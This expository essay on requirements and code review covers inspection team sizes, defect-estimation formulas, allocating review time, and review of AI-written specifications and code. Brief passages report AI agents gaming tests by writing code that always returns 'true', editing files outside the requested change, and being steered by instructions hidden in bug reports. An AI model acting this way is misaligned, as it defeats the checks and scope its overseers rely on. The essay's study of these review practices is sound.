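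*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) uses a more general version of the formula for reviewers of unequal ability, which multiplies together each person's probability of missing a defect. If three people find 40, 20 and 15 percent of the defects, together they would find 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 59 percent. Three people who each find the average, 25 percent, would together find 58 percent, so differences in ability hardly change the prediction here.

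In a 1995 experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, students reviewed two requirements documents in teams of three. The median individual detection rate was 26 percent for the water-level document and 19 percent for the cruise-control document. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results of teams that used no set method. It also includes the NASA experiments on the cash machine and parking garage documents, where the researchers merged three people's lists without a meeting.

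| Documents and reading technique | One reviewer | Formula for three | Three reviewers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level, no set method | 26% | 60% | 43% |
| Cruise control, no set method | 19% | 47% | 31% |
| NASA 1994, usual technique | 21% | 51% | 44% |
| NASA 1995, usual technique | 25% | 58% | 48% |
| NASA 1994, perspectives | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| NASA 1995, perspectives | 32% | 69% | 62% |

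The formula's estimates are too high in every row, by 16 or 17 percentage points for the teams that met and by 5 to 10 points for the merged lists.

### Why three people find less than predicted

Meetings explain a small part of the gap. The student teams in the 1995 experiment had a net loss of about three percentage points at their meetings, which leaves 13 or 14 points to explain.

Most of the rest probably comes from overlap in what reviewers find. The formula gives every defect the same chance of discovery, but some are much easier to notice than others, so several reviewers find the same easy ones without anyone finding the hard ones.

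Suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing each easy defect and a 2 percent chance of noticing each hard one. One reviewer would find 26 percent of the defects on average, as in the water-level experiment. Three reviewers would find 87.5 percent of the easy defects but only 6 percent of the hard ones, or 47 percent overall. Subtracting three points for the meeting gives about 44 percent, close to the 43 percent that the teams found. This split is invented, and others would fit as well, but it shows that unequal difficulty can account for a gap of this size.

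Reviewers can reduce the overlap by reading in different ways. On the NASA documents, the formula overestimated by 6 to 10 points when people used their usual technique and by 3 to 7 points when they read from different perspectives. *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) provides more direct evidence, reporting that the defects found by perspective teams overlapped less than those found by checklist teams. Checklist teams also benefited more from meetings, judging by the new defects they found there and the false alarms they removed.

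### Nine teams and one document

An organisation can have several teams inspect the same document separately and then merge their lists of defects, instead of adding people to one team. Martin and Tsai proposed this method for mission-critical software in *N-Fold Inspection* (1990). Their pilot study used a 22-page requirements document for a railroad control system, with 99 planted defects. Teams of three computer engineering students had six hours to review it.

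Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, repeated the study with nine teams. On average, a single team found 35 percent of the planted defects, and all nine together found 78 percent.

*The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi) then tested two much shorter documents: a two-page description of a costume shop's stock and customer records, with 18 planted defects, and a three-page description of a missile launcher, with 17. Most of the student reviewers were in their final year, but two groups had taken only two basic programming courses. The table also shows the formula's prediction, which treats each team as one independent reviewer.

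| Students and document | Number of teams | One team | Formula for all teams | All teams, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final year, railroad | 9 | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Final year, costume shop | 7 | 39% | 97% | 83% |
| Final year, missile launcher | 8 | 36% | 97% | 76% |
| Beginners, missile launcher | 7 | 20% | 79% | 59% |
| Beginners, costume shop | 8 | 23% | 88% | 62% |

According to the formula, nine teams should have missed 2 percent of the railroad defects, but they missed 22 percent. The formula's error grows with the number of teams because each new team mostly finds defects that another team has already reported. These students also had similar training, so they probably overlooked similar defects.

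More time would not have helped much. One class had 20 minutes for the costume shop document and another had 40, and their results were roughly the same.

In the 20-minute class, no defect appeared on all seven teams' lists, and three of the 18 defects appeared on none. According to the paper's appendix, all three were omissions. For example, the document did not define what an invoice contains. This may be a coincidence, because 11 of the 18 planted defects were omissions. But instructions clearly mattered. In another class, the instructor did not explain that students should also look for missing information and functions, and they found so few of these defects that the researchers discarded the experiment.

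### A model with a ceiling

Kantorowitz and colleagues built a statistical model that ranks defects from easiest to hardest to find. In this model, a single team has a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest defect, and the chance falls in a straight line along the ranking until it reaches zero. No team would ever find the defects beyond that point.

Let x be a defect's position in the order, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let c be the share of defects that a team has any chance of finding. One team's chance of finding the defect is:

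p(x) = 0.9 × (1 − x/c) if x is less than c, and 0 otherwise

For each defect, the model calculates the chance that at least one of j teams finds it as 1 − (1 − p)^j, where p is one team's chance of finding that defect, and then averages the results. The researchers estimated c, the upper limit on the share of defects that any number of teams can find, at about 80 percent for the final-year students and 60 percent for the beginners. With c at 80 percent, the model predicts that one team finds 36 percent of the defects, three teams find 58 percent and nine find 71 percent.

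This is closer to the measurements than the simple formula, though it is 7 points too low for the nine railroad teams. The ceiling is less certain. The researchers estimated it partly from the defects that no team had found, but seven teams can all miss a defect that is possible to find. If each team has a 10 percent chance of noticing it, all seven will miss it 48 percent of the time. The teams that read the costume shop document also averaged 83 percent together, which is above the supposed ceiling. It is safer to treat c as a rough description of what seven to nine similar teams achieve.

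Kantorowitz and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 90 percent for professionals, but this is a guess.

### Bigger teams and second sessions

An experiment at Lucent found no benefit from having more than two reviewers. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 code inspections over 18 months while developers wrote a compiler for telephone switches. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code a team of one, two or four reviewers, mostly drawn from 11 experienced developers. A separate team inspected some pieces a second time, and for some of these the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

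Pairs found more defects per thousand lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two pairs working separately did no better than one team of four. Repairing the defects between sessions did not reliably help either, and with pairs it doubled the typical time to complete an inspection, from about 10 working days to 20.

This result is puzzling given what reviewers found when reading alone. Members of four-person teams each found as many defects as members of pairs did, and in the typical inspection no two reviewers had found the same defect, so four people should have brought about twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have rejected more genuine defects at the meeting. Larger teams did reject more reports, but most reports concerned style or were false alarms, so many of those rejections may have been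 correct.

The gain may also have been too small to detect. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and the median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four per inspection. Each inspection covered different code, so a low count could mean a poor review or code with few defects.

Boodoo and colleagues used simulations to show that a small experiment can easily miss a gain from larger teams. They compared teams of two with teams of four, in cases where the larger teams did find more defects. With five teams of each size, the simulated experiment detected the difference only 58 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent with ten of each. Porter and colleagues had more than ten of each, with 26 single-session inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four. But the simulation assumed that every team read the same document, so an experiment with different code each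 time would need more inspections.

Boodoo and colleagues also had 16 professionals inspect the same 18-page software design, then pooled the defect lists for every possible group of 2 to 15 of them. Larger groups found more defects, though each extra person added fewer. They calculated that two is the best group size only if finding and fixing a defect later costs less than four times what it costs for one reviewer to find it. They assumed that meetings neither add nor lose defects, which favours larger groups.

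The time reviewers spend in meetings might be better spent on a second reading. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues tested this in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* with 21 graduate students, using the water-level and cruise-control documents. All the students first read a document alone for up to two and a half hours. Some then met for the same length of time, while others read it alone again.

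| Procedure for a team of three | Water level | Cruise control | All inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone, then search alone again | 47% | 42% | 46% |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Read alone without noting defects, then search together | 38% | 15% | 19% |

The overall figures exaggerate the advantage, because four of the five teams that read twice had the water-level document, which was easier. Teams that read twice still did best on each document. McCarthy and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because there were only 13 inspections, and some cells of the table contain a single team. The result is consistent with evidence from the other requirements experiments that meetings lose about as many defects as they add.

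### Estimating the rest from planted defects

In a real project, a team can estimate how many defects remain by planting some before the review.

Suppose someone plants 10 defects in a draft, and the reviewers find 4 of them along with 12 genuine ones. They found 40 percent of the planted defects. If they found the same share of the genuine ones, the draft began with 12 / 0.40 = 30 genuine defects, and 18 remain.

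With only ten planted defects, the estimate is imprecise. The estimated total would be 24 if the reviewers had found five of them, and 40 if they had found three.

The calculation also assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as genuine ones, but Boodoo and colleagues warn that planted ones may be easier to notice. If the reviewers in the example found only 25 percent of the genuine defects, the draft began with 48 and still has 36, twice the estimate. Planted defects should therefore resemble genuine ones as closely as possible. Planting only wrong numbers, such as a £500 limit, does not help estimate how many missing cases remain.

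### Estimating the rest from overlap

A capture-recapture estimate does not require planted defects. Biologists use the method to count wild animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For a specification, two checks take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = (found by check 1 × found by check 2) / found by both

We can apply the formula to the AI-written Lean specifications that Wang and colleagues checked. A reviewer found 12 specification errors, and attempts to write proofs exposed five, three of which the reviewer also found. The estimated total is 12 × 5 / 3 = 20 errors. The two checks together found 14, so about six would remain.

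The reviewer had found three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed, or 60 percent. If the 12 errors the reviewer found were also 60 percent of all the errors, there were 20 in total.

A proof that a file's postcondition agrees with its runnable version can expose a mistake in one of them, but it could not expose the nine misunderstandings that both versions shared.

The 60 percent rate therefore comes only from errors that a proof attempt can expose. The formula applies the same rate to the shared misunderstandings. The reviewer found nine of these, which gives an estimate of 15 shared misunderstandings. Adding the five errors that the proof attempts exposed brings the total to 20 errors. If the reviewer noticed 90 percent of the shared misunderstandings, the total would be 15 errors, and if they noticed 30 percent, it would be 35. The proof attempts provide no evidence about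 which rate is right.

The counts are also very small, so the estimate depends heavily on one or two shared errors. With the same counts of 12 and five, an overlap of two errors would give an estimated total of 30, and an overlap of four would give 15.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes AI-written specifications that passed a proof-based check for equivalence but turned out to be defective in a second proof-based check, when the AI model Claude tried to prove programs correct against them. An estimate of the remaining defects that treated these two checks as independent could be wrong.

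When two checks are too similar, the estimate is too low. In the earlier example with easy and hard defects, suppose the draft contains 100 defects. Two reviewers each find about 26, mostly easy ones, and have about 12.5 in common. The formula gives 26 × 26 / 12.5, or about 54 defects, a little over half the true number.

Repeated runs of the same AI model are an extreme case, and in Litvak's test they found no additional errors. If a second run reports exactly the same defects as the first, the formula implies that none remain.

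Porter and colleagues rejected the method for their code inspections, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

When two reviewers search in much the same way, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep reviewing, but the draft may still have many defects even if the estimate is low.

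### A 30-page draft with 40 defects

We can use the measured detection rates to estimate roughly how many defects remain in a 30-page requirements draft after review. We assume that the draft contains 40 defects before review and that every reviewer has time to read all of it, about three hours at ten pages an hour.

| Reviewers | Share found | Defects found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, central estimate | 25% | 10 | 30 |
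| One reviewer, typical range | 20–33% | 8–13 | 27–32 |
| Team of three, central estimate | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| Team of three, typical range | 25–60% | 10–24 | 16–30 |

Under the formula for independent reviewers, a team of three would find 58 percent of the defects and leave 17 instead of 24. Nine teams that did as well as those that reviewed the railroad document would still leave about nine defects.

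Nobody has measured whether these rates are lower for AI drafts, so the next table shows the effect of two possible reductions. The first is one fifth, which would lower a single reviewer's rate from 25 to 20 percent, as in the earlier example of an AI draft with fewer wording defects. The second is one half, which is deliberately pessimistic.

| Effect of AI authorship on the detection rate | Left by one reviewer | Left by a team of three |
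|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 |
| Falls by one fifth | 32 | 27 |
| Falls by one half | 35 | 32 |

If the detection rate falls by one fifth, the approved draft contains only two or three more defects, because reviewers miss most defects anyway. If it falls by half, a team of three would leave more defects than a single reviewer normally does.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Detection rates for one reviewer and a team of three | Measured on human-written requirements; the central values are judgments based on the experiments |
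| 78 percent for nine teams | Measured with students and planted defects |
| 40 defects in the draft | Assumed |
| Enough time to read every page | Assumed |
| Lower detection rate for AI drafts | Assumed, in both direction and size |

The assumed number of defects affects the result most. Inspectors at JPL found about 1.7 defects per page of requirements, which would be 51 in 30 pages, so 40 may be too low. If the draft contained 60 defects and the detection rates stayed the same, one reviewer would leave 45 and a team of three would leave 36. In both cases, more defects would remain than if the draft had 40 and AI authorship halved the detection rate.

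## Where should limited review time go?

After a team of three has reviewed the 30-page draft, about 24 of its 40 defects remain, and some would do far more damage than others. The team can influence which defects it misses by choosing which pages to spend its time on.

Reviewers should spend their next hour on the part of the draft where it would remove the most expected harm. They can estimate this for each part by multiplying the number of defects it probably still contains, the share of those defects that an hour of reading would find, and the average harm from leaving one in.

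### Six hours for two parts of a draft

Suppose one part of the cash machine's specification covers payments and the other covers the wording on the screens. Each part contains ten defects, and a payment defect costs ten times as much as a screen defect. The team has six hours in all. After t hours of reading one part, the share of its defects that the team has missed is:

share missed = e^(−t/2)

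Here e is about 2.718, so reviewers find 39 percent of a part's remaining defects in each hour they spend on it. If a screen defect causes a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss starts at 100 for the payment part and 10 for the screen part. The table shows how much of that loss each hour of review removes.

| Hour spent on the part | Loss removed, payments | Loss removed, screens |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 39.3 | 3.9 |
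| 2nd | 23.9 | 2.4 |
| 3rd | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| 4th | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| 5th | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 6th | 3.2 | 0.3 |

A fifth hour on payments still removes more than a first hour on the screens, but a sixth does not, so the sixth hour should go to the screens. If the team can divide its time more finely, the best split gives payments 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6, more hours than the screens, because an extra minute is then worth the same in both parts.

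| Hours on payments and screens | Payment defects left | Screen defects left | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24.5 |
| 5.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 15.0 |

The best split leaves more defects than the equal split (7.8 compared with 4.5) and has a lower detection rate (61 percent compared with 78 percent). A manager who judged reviews by detection rate would therefore choose the wrong split.

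The curve assumes that both parts are equally hard to read, each hour finds the same share of what remains, and enough reading would find everything. The experiments with many teams contradict the last assumption. Suppose a fifth of the defects in each part are impossible to find by reading. The weighted loss rises to 41.6 for the equal split and 33.3 for the uneven one, but the best split stays the same, because the team misses that fifth however it divides its hours.

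The curve also overstates how quickly reviewers find defects, since it implies that six hours on one part would find 95 percent of them. A slower reviewer might find 25 percent of a part's defects in three hours and 25 percent of the rest in the next three. Splitting the six hours equally would then leave a loss of 82.5, while spending them all on payments would leave 66.3. At this pace the screens should get no time, so slow detection strengthens the case for concentrating on the part where missed defects cause the greatest loss.

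The model leaves out contradictions between the two parts, which a reviewer can notice only by at least skimming the screens.

### Ranking the parts by risk

The calculation assumes that the team knows in which part errors do more damage. If it spends 5.3 hours on the wrong part, the loss is 71.3, nearly three times the loss from an equal split. A team that is unsure should divide its time more evenly. If it sees an 80 percent chance that errors in payments do more damage and a 20 percent chance that errors in the screens do, it should spend about 4.1 hours on payments. Its expected loss is then 21.4, slightly lower than with an equal split.

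The harm a defect in a specification does depends partly on whether anything later would expose it. Customers will complain about an unreadable screen on the first day. But a wrong limit of £500 will pass every test written from the draft, and a missing rule about jammed machines may cause no trouble until a machine jams. Numbers, permissions, irreversible actions and failure cases therefore deserve more review time than their length suggests.

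OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, ranks code in a similar way in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It asks for extra scrutiny when an AI changes files that run automatically while a program is being built, tested or installed. It also singles out files that hold standing instructions for AI coding tools, since one bad line there affects everything the tool writes afterwards. OWASP chose these files based on what an attacker could do with them, and it gives no figures on how many more faults the extra scrutiny finds.

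OWASP also warns that AI agents often edit files outside the requested change, and that reviewers who concentrate on the request overlook those edits. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. A reviewer who ranks requirements by topic could make the same mistake with a specification, because an AI tool asked to redraft the screen wording might also alter a payment rule. The reviewer should therefore first have software list every requirement that changed, and only then decide which to read closely.

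### What developers at Microsoft reported

Code reviewers already have to make such choices. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Not everyone saw every question, and 322 answered one about how their reviewing had changed since AI began writing code. Of these, 71 percent agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. In addition, 56 percent agreed that they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem, while 15 percent disagreed.

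The interviews suggest two reasons for the shift. AI tools remove many small errors before a person looks, which frees reviewers to think about the design. Reviewers also have so many changes to read that some have to skip the details. In the survey, 47 percent said they now fail more often than before to be as thorough as they want, while 19 percent said they fail less often. The shift is therefore poor evidence that somebody else is taking care of the details.

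Developers also reported, by 44 to 20 percent, that authors discuss designs with them less in advance. Many reviewers presumably first see the design after the code exists, when changes take more work. Reviewing a specification would move that discussion earlier.

Newman and colleagues then asked which strategies had helped. Respondents picked up to two from those they had used or seen in use.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
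|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unstated knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Ask for review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
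| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Tools or processes for choosing what to review first | 17% | 8% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The last column is biased towards common strategies, because respondents could only choose ones they had encountered. Few had encountered training sessions, for example, but most of those who had seem to have put them in their top two. Explaining the author's intent was both commonly encountered and often chosen.

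Newman and colleagues also asked developers about eight ways to ration attention, and estimated the probability that a respondent would rank each one first. The probability was 0.16 for both being selective within a change and setting aside more time, and 0.13 for judging a change's risk to decide how closely to read it. If all eight strategies were equally helpful, each would have a probability of 0.125. The differences are small and the uncertainty intervals overlap, so these developers did not clearly prefer ranking by risk to spending more time.

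Newman and colleagues caution that a strategy people find helpful may not make reviews more effective. Respondents who used AI to review code also found it no easier to keep up with the volume, although they may have turned to AI because their workloads were the heaviest. Still, the advice about intent fits specifications well. If the developer records the bank's £300 limit and its source, any colleague can see that £500 in the draft is wrong.

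### Questions the reader has to answer

Choosing the right pages helps only if the reviewer reads them actively. In 1985, David Parnas and David Weiss proposed active design reviews, in which the designers write questions that reviewers must answer from the document. A reviewer can say yes to "Is the daily limit clear?" without checking, but has to find the rule and apply it to answer "A customer has already taken £250 today. Which requests must the machine refuse?" A wrong or missing answer suggests that the document has a defect or that the reviewer misunderstood it.

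The scenarios that Porter and colleagues tested also require readers to produce something, and they helped readers find more defects in some experiments but not in others. If a model writes the scenario questions from its own draft, they will probably not cover a jammed machine that the draft never mentions. Someone who knows the bank should therefore write at least some of the questions before reading the draft.

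Writing test cases also makes a reader work through each requirement. Fogelström and Gorschek compared this method with checklist-based inspection in *Test-case Driven versus Checklist-based Inspections of Software Requirements*. In the procedure they studied, a test engineer writes outline tests for each requirement, notes every defect that makes the tests hard to write, and then goes through the results with the product manager who owns the requirements. The tests stay attached to the requirements for later use.

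In the experiment, 21 master's students, working alone, each reviewed two four-page documents, with up to three hours per document. One described a cash machine and had 17 major faults; the other described an online shop and had 19. The researchers had planted about half of the faults, and the students discovered the rest. Major faults included missing, wrong, unclear, untestable and conflicting requirements, but not spelling or wording errors. One group used the checklist in the morning and wrote test cases in the afternoon, and the other did the reverse.

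| | Group 1, checklist | Group 1, test cases | Group 2, checklist | Group 2, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults found | 27% | 39% | 20% | 31% |
| Minutes spent | 93 | 93 | 54 | 97 |
| Major faults found per hour | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| False alarms, as a share of all reports | 63% | 51% | 62% | 42% |

Both groups found significantly more of the major faults by writing test cases than by checklist review. But the difference in faults found per hour went in opposite directions for the two groups, and neither was significant. Group 2 spent much less time on its checklist review and stopped while faults were still fairly easy to find, which may explain its high hourly rate with the checklist.

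The result could also be due to the cash machine's faults being easier to find, because every student used the checklist on the shop document and wrote test cases for the cash machine. Fogelström and Gorschek tried to make the documents similar and asked independent experts to compare them, but acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

The hourly rate understates the value of test cases for a team that is short of time, because somebody has to write tests anyway and part of the review time goes towards that work. The students also raised fewer false alarms, which saves time afterwards. An AI could write the tests in seconds, but then no person would have worked through the requirement. OWASP warns that tests written by the agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance.

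### Judging cases instead of sentences

Reviewers can also judge examples of what the draft permits. Instead of the sentence about the limit, a bank employee might see a case in which a customer who has already taken £300 today asks for another £100 and receives it. The employee can tell that this is wrong without interpreting a rule. Cases can also expose omissions. If software generates a case in which the notes jam after the machine has debited the account, reviewers can see that the draft doesn't cover what happens next.

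The direct evidence so far is discouraging, since constructing examples did not make participants more accurate in Hurley and colleagues' experiment. The experiment did not test having an AI tool propose the awkward cases so that the person only has to judge them.

How much a reviewer catches by checking example cases would depend on which cases are chosen. A reviewer who approves ten ordinary cash withdrawals still doesn't know whether the specification handles one at midnight correctly. Cases at the edges of a rule are worth the most review time, such as a withdrawal of exactly £300 when that is the limit, a withdrawal of £0, or two withdrawals at the same moment from different machines.

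### Software that picks out doubtful requirements

Fidelity probes generate questions of this kind automatically. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, developed them at AWS for replacing old software. Before a team replaces such a program, it often has to write down what the program does, and an AI may draft that description. The check has three steps:

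1. A language model reads the old program and writes a question about its behaviour, together with the answer.
2. A model that sees only the specification answers the same question.
3. Another call to a model compares the two answers.

If the answers disagree, the specification either contradicts the program or lacks the information. In one example, the program gives a 15 percent discount on an order of exactly 1,000. A specification that puts this discount at 20 percent contradicts the program, and one that omits the extra discount for premium customers lacks information.

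The researchers tested whether probes would point people to the right places by comparing the probes with an audit of a commercial system's requirements that professional analysts had carried out independently.

| | Flagged by probes | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts objected | 33 | 10 | 43 |
| Analysts did not object | 374 | 455 | 829 |
| Total | 407 | 465 | 872 |

A reviewer who read only the flagged requirements would read 47 percent of all requirements and see 77 percent of the 43 that the analysts objected to. The analysts objected to about 8 percent of the flagged requirements and 2 percent of the others, so an hour spent on flagged requirements would probably find nearly four times as many of these as an hour spent on the others. The 374 flagged requirements that the analysts did not object to are not all false alarms, because the audit was not exhaustive and the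 comparison used incomplete excerpts of the documents. But reading nearly half of a specification is a lot of work, and the reviewer would miss ten of the 43.

Specialists don't always agree about the probes' findings. When five of them judged 24 findings from another system, a majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the vote tied on the other two. They unanimously confirmed six of the seven findings about data and business rules but disagreed about those on screens and navigation. Whether an omitted screen detail is a defect depends on what the new system has to preserve, so a team should agree on those requirements before the review.

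Erata and colleagues also let a model correct the specifications. On 15 programs from a sample credit-card application, agreement with the code rose from 59 to 89 percent over seven rounds. The gains slowed because each round also broke some answers that had been right. If a round repairs a share π of the wrong answers and breaks a share r of the right ones, progress stops when agreement reaches:

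π / (π + r)

In the last round, the model corrected 37 percent of the wrong answers and made 2.9 percent of the right ones wrong on the 13 programs that could be understood on their own. At those rates, agreement cannot rise above about 93 percent. An expert who checked 30 individual edits found that five had introduced incorrect claims. That error rate is high enough that automatic edits should be among the first things reviewers check.

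Probes need an existing program to supply the answers, so they do not work for a new feature. They also treat that program as correct. If the bank's old machines allow £500 by mistake, a probe will flag the specification's correct £300 limit.

### Random deep audits

A team that reads only high-risk or flagged pages cannot find out if its ranking is wrong, so it should spend some of its time on parts chosen at random. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a thorough version of this random review for companies that develop advanced AI, where they fear that people approve work they no longer understand.

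An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without an AI's help. If they could not, they would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until they understood it. The auditor would check whether they had understood the work when they approved it or had only crammed for the meeting.

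Reviewers who pick at random which approvals to audit can calculate how many audits are enough. If a share f of all approvals would fail an audit, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of approvals that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

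The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 40 percent of them, a true failure rate of 25 percent looks like 10 percent, and the number of audits needed for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure rises from 17 to 44.

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at any company and describe their grading rules as immature. They expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, which fits the earlier research on accountability. A simpler audit could work for specifications. Each week, a colleague could choose one approved section and ask the approver, without the document open, what happens when a machine jams or why the limit is £300. This would find few defects directly, but it would show whether approvers had understood the text.

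### Reading only what was proved

A machine-checked proof can spare reviewers most of the reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made it with Claude, the company's AI, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

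Lean's users certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four questions the users had to settle. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis.

| Question | What settled it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it for Mathlib |
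| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent programs compared them |
| Is every step valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

Only the question about meaning required people to read and understand mathematics.

The reader must also know what the proof assumes. Lean accepts statements called axioms without proof, and an author could add an axiom that makes a false theorem provable. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the axioms behind the release's five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland also confirmed that the release's Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. This check matters because altering a definition could change what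 the theorem means without changing its wording.

Reviewers also assume that the checkers work correctly. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a number of bugs in Lean's own checker and in other checkers in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Breitner responded by creating a checker with a proof of its own correctness, and Lean's users ran it on Alpöge's proof. Running several unrelated checkers also helps, since they are unlikely to share a bug that makes them accept the same false proof.

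People still have to read about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows how much can depend on one symbol. The release also proves versions of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Roughly, in these versions, every point inside a certain strip where such a function equals zero lies on the strip's middle line. Some of the functions also equal zero on the strip's edge, so the statement excludes the edge with a "less than" sign. With "less than or equal to", it would be false. That mistake would at least have made a proof impossible. If the strip had been too narrow, the theorem would have been easier to prove but less meaningful, and no checker would have detected the problem.

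Proofs of software change what reviewers should read in the same way. If a computer has proved that the cash machine's program meets its formal specification, spending an hour comparing the two removes no expected harm. Reviewers should spend that hour on the formulas, the definitions they use, and assumptions such as that the central server never loses a customer's running total.

However, the cash machine's formulas are much more likely to be wrong than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had known the hypothesis since 1859, and many experts had examined its formal version before anyone proved it, whereas a specification for a new feature may have had only one reader. Even among the 300 short Lean files that Wang and colleagues studied, 13 had a faulty precondition or postcondition. A proof also covers only the properties somebody wrote down, so if no formula mentions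 jams, the program can handle them in any way.

### Does a person have to read everything?

Some companies no longer have people read the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, that works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People there don't write code either. AI agents build the software from specifications and test it against scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish.

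The team found that ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true". It therefore stores many scenarios in a place the coding agents cannot change, and a language model judges what share of the results would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the outside services its software uses, such as Slack and Google Docs. McCarthy gives no defect counts, so the essay shows that a team can work this way but not how good the software is. A model that judges another model's work may also make the same mistakes.

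OWASP takes the opposite position and wants every AI-assisted change to have a human owner who has reviewed and understood it. It does not accept an AI's approval as a substitute. One reason is that an AI tool cannot be held responsible for the code. The other is security. Agents read text from strangers, such as bug reports, where an attacker can hide instructions to write harmful code, and scenarios about ordinary users may never trigger that code.

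Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, and holds them responsible for the result. Its developers adopted this policy, *General Resolution* (2026), in August after considering eight proposals. Newman and colleagues cite Debian as also requiring human review of every change, but the resolution is milder than that. It does not require a second person to review the work, so a developer who reads and tests what they asked an AI to write would meet the standard.

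Requiring people to review everything does not give them the time to do it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without a comment, and such approvals would formally satisfy most review policies. When time is short, assigning a named owner to every change and reading the risky ones closely would probably prevent more harm than looking at everything quickly. OWASP would not accept that compromise, and no experiment appears to have compared the two approaches.

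The two sides disagree much less about specifications than about code. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole, so people still decide on the £300 limit. But its rule removes the chance that a programmer reading the code will notice £500 and ask about it. A team that stops reading code should expect each missed defect in a specification to do more harm, and should spend some of the hours it saves on reading the specification.
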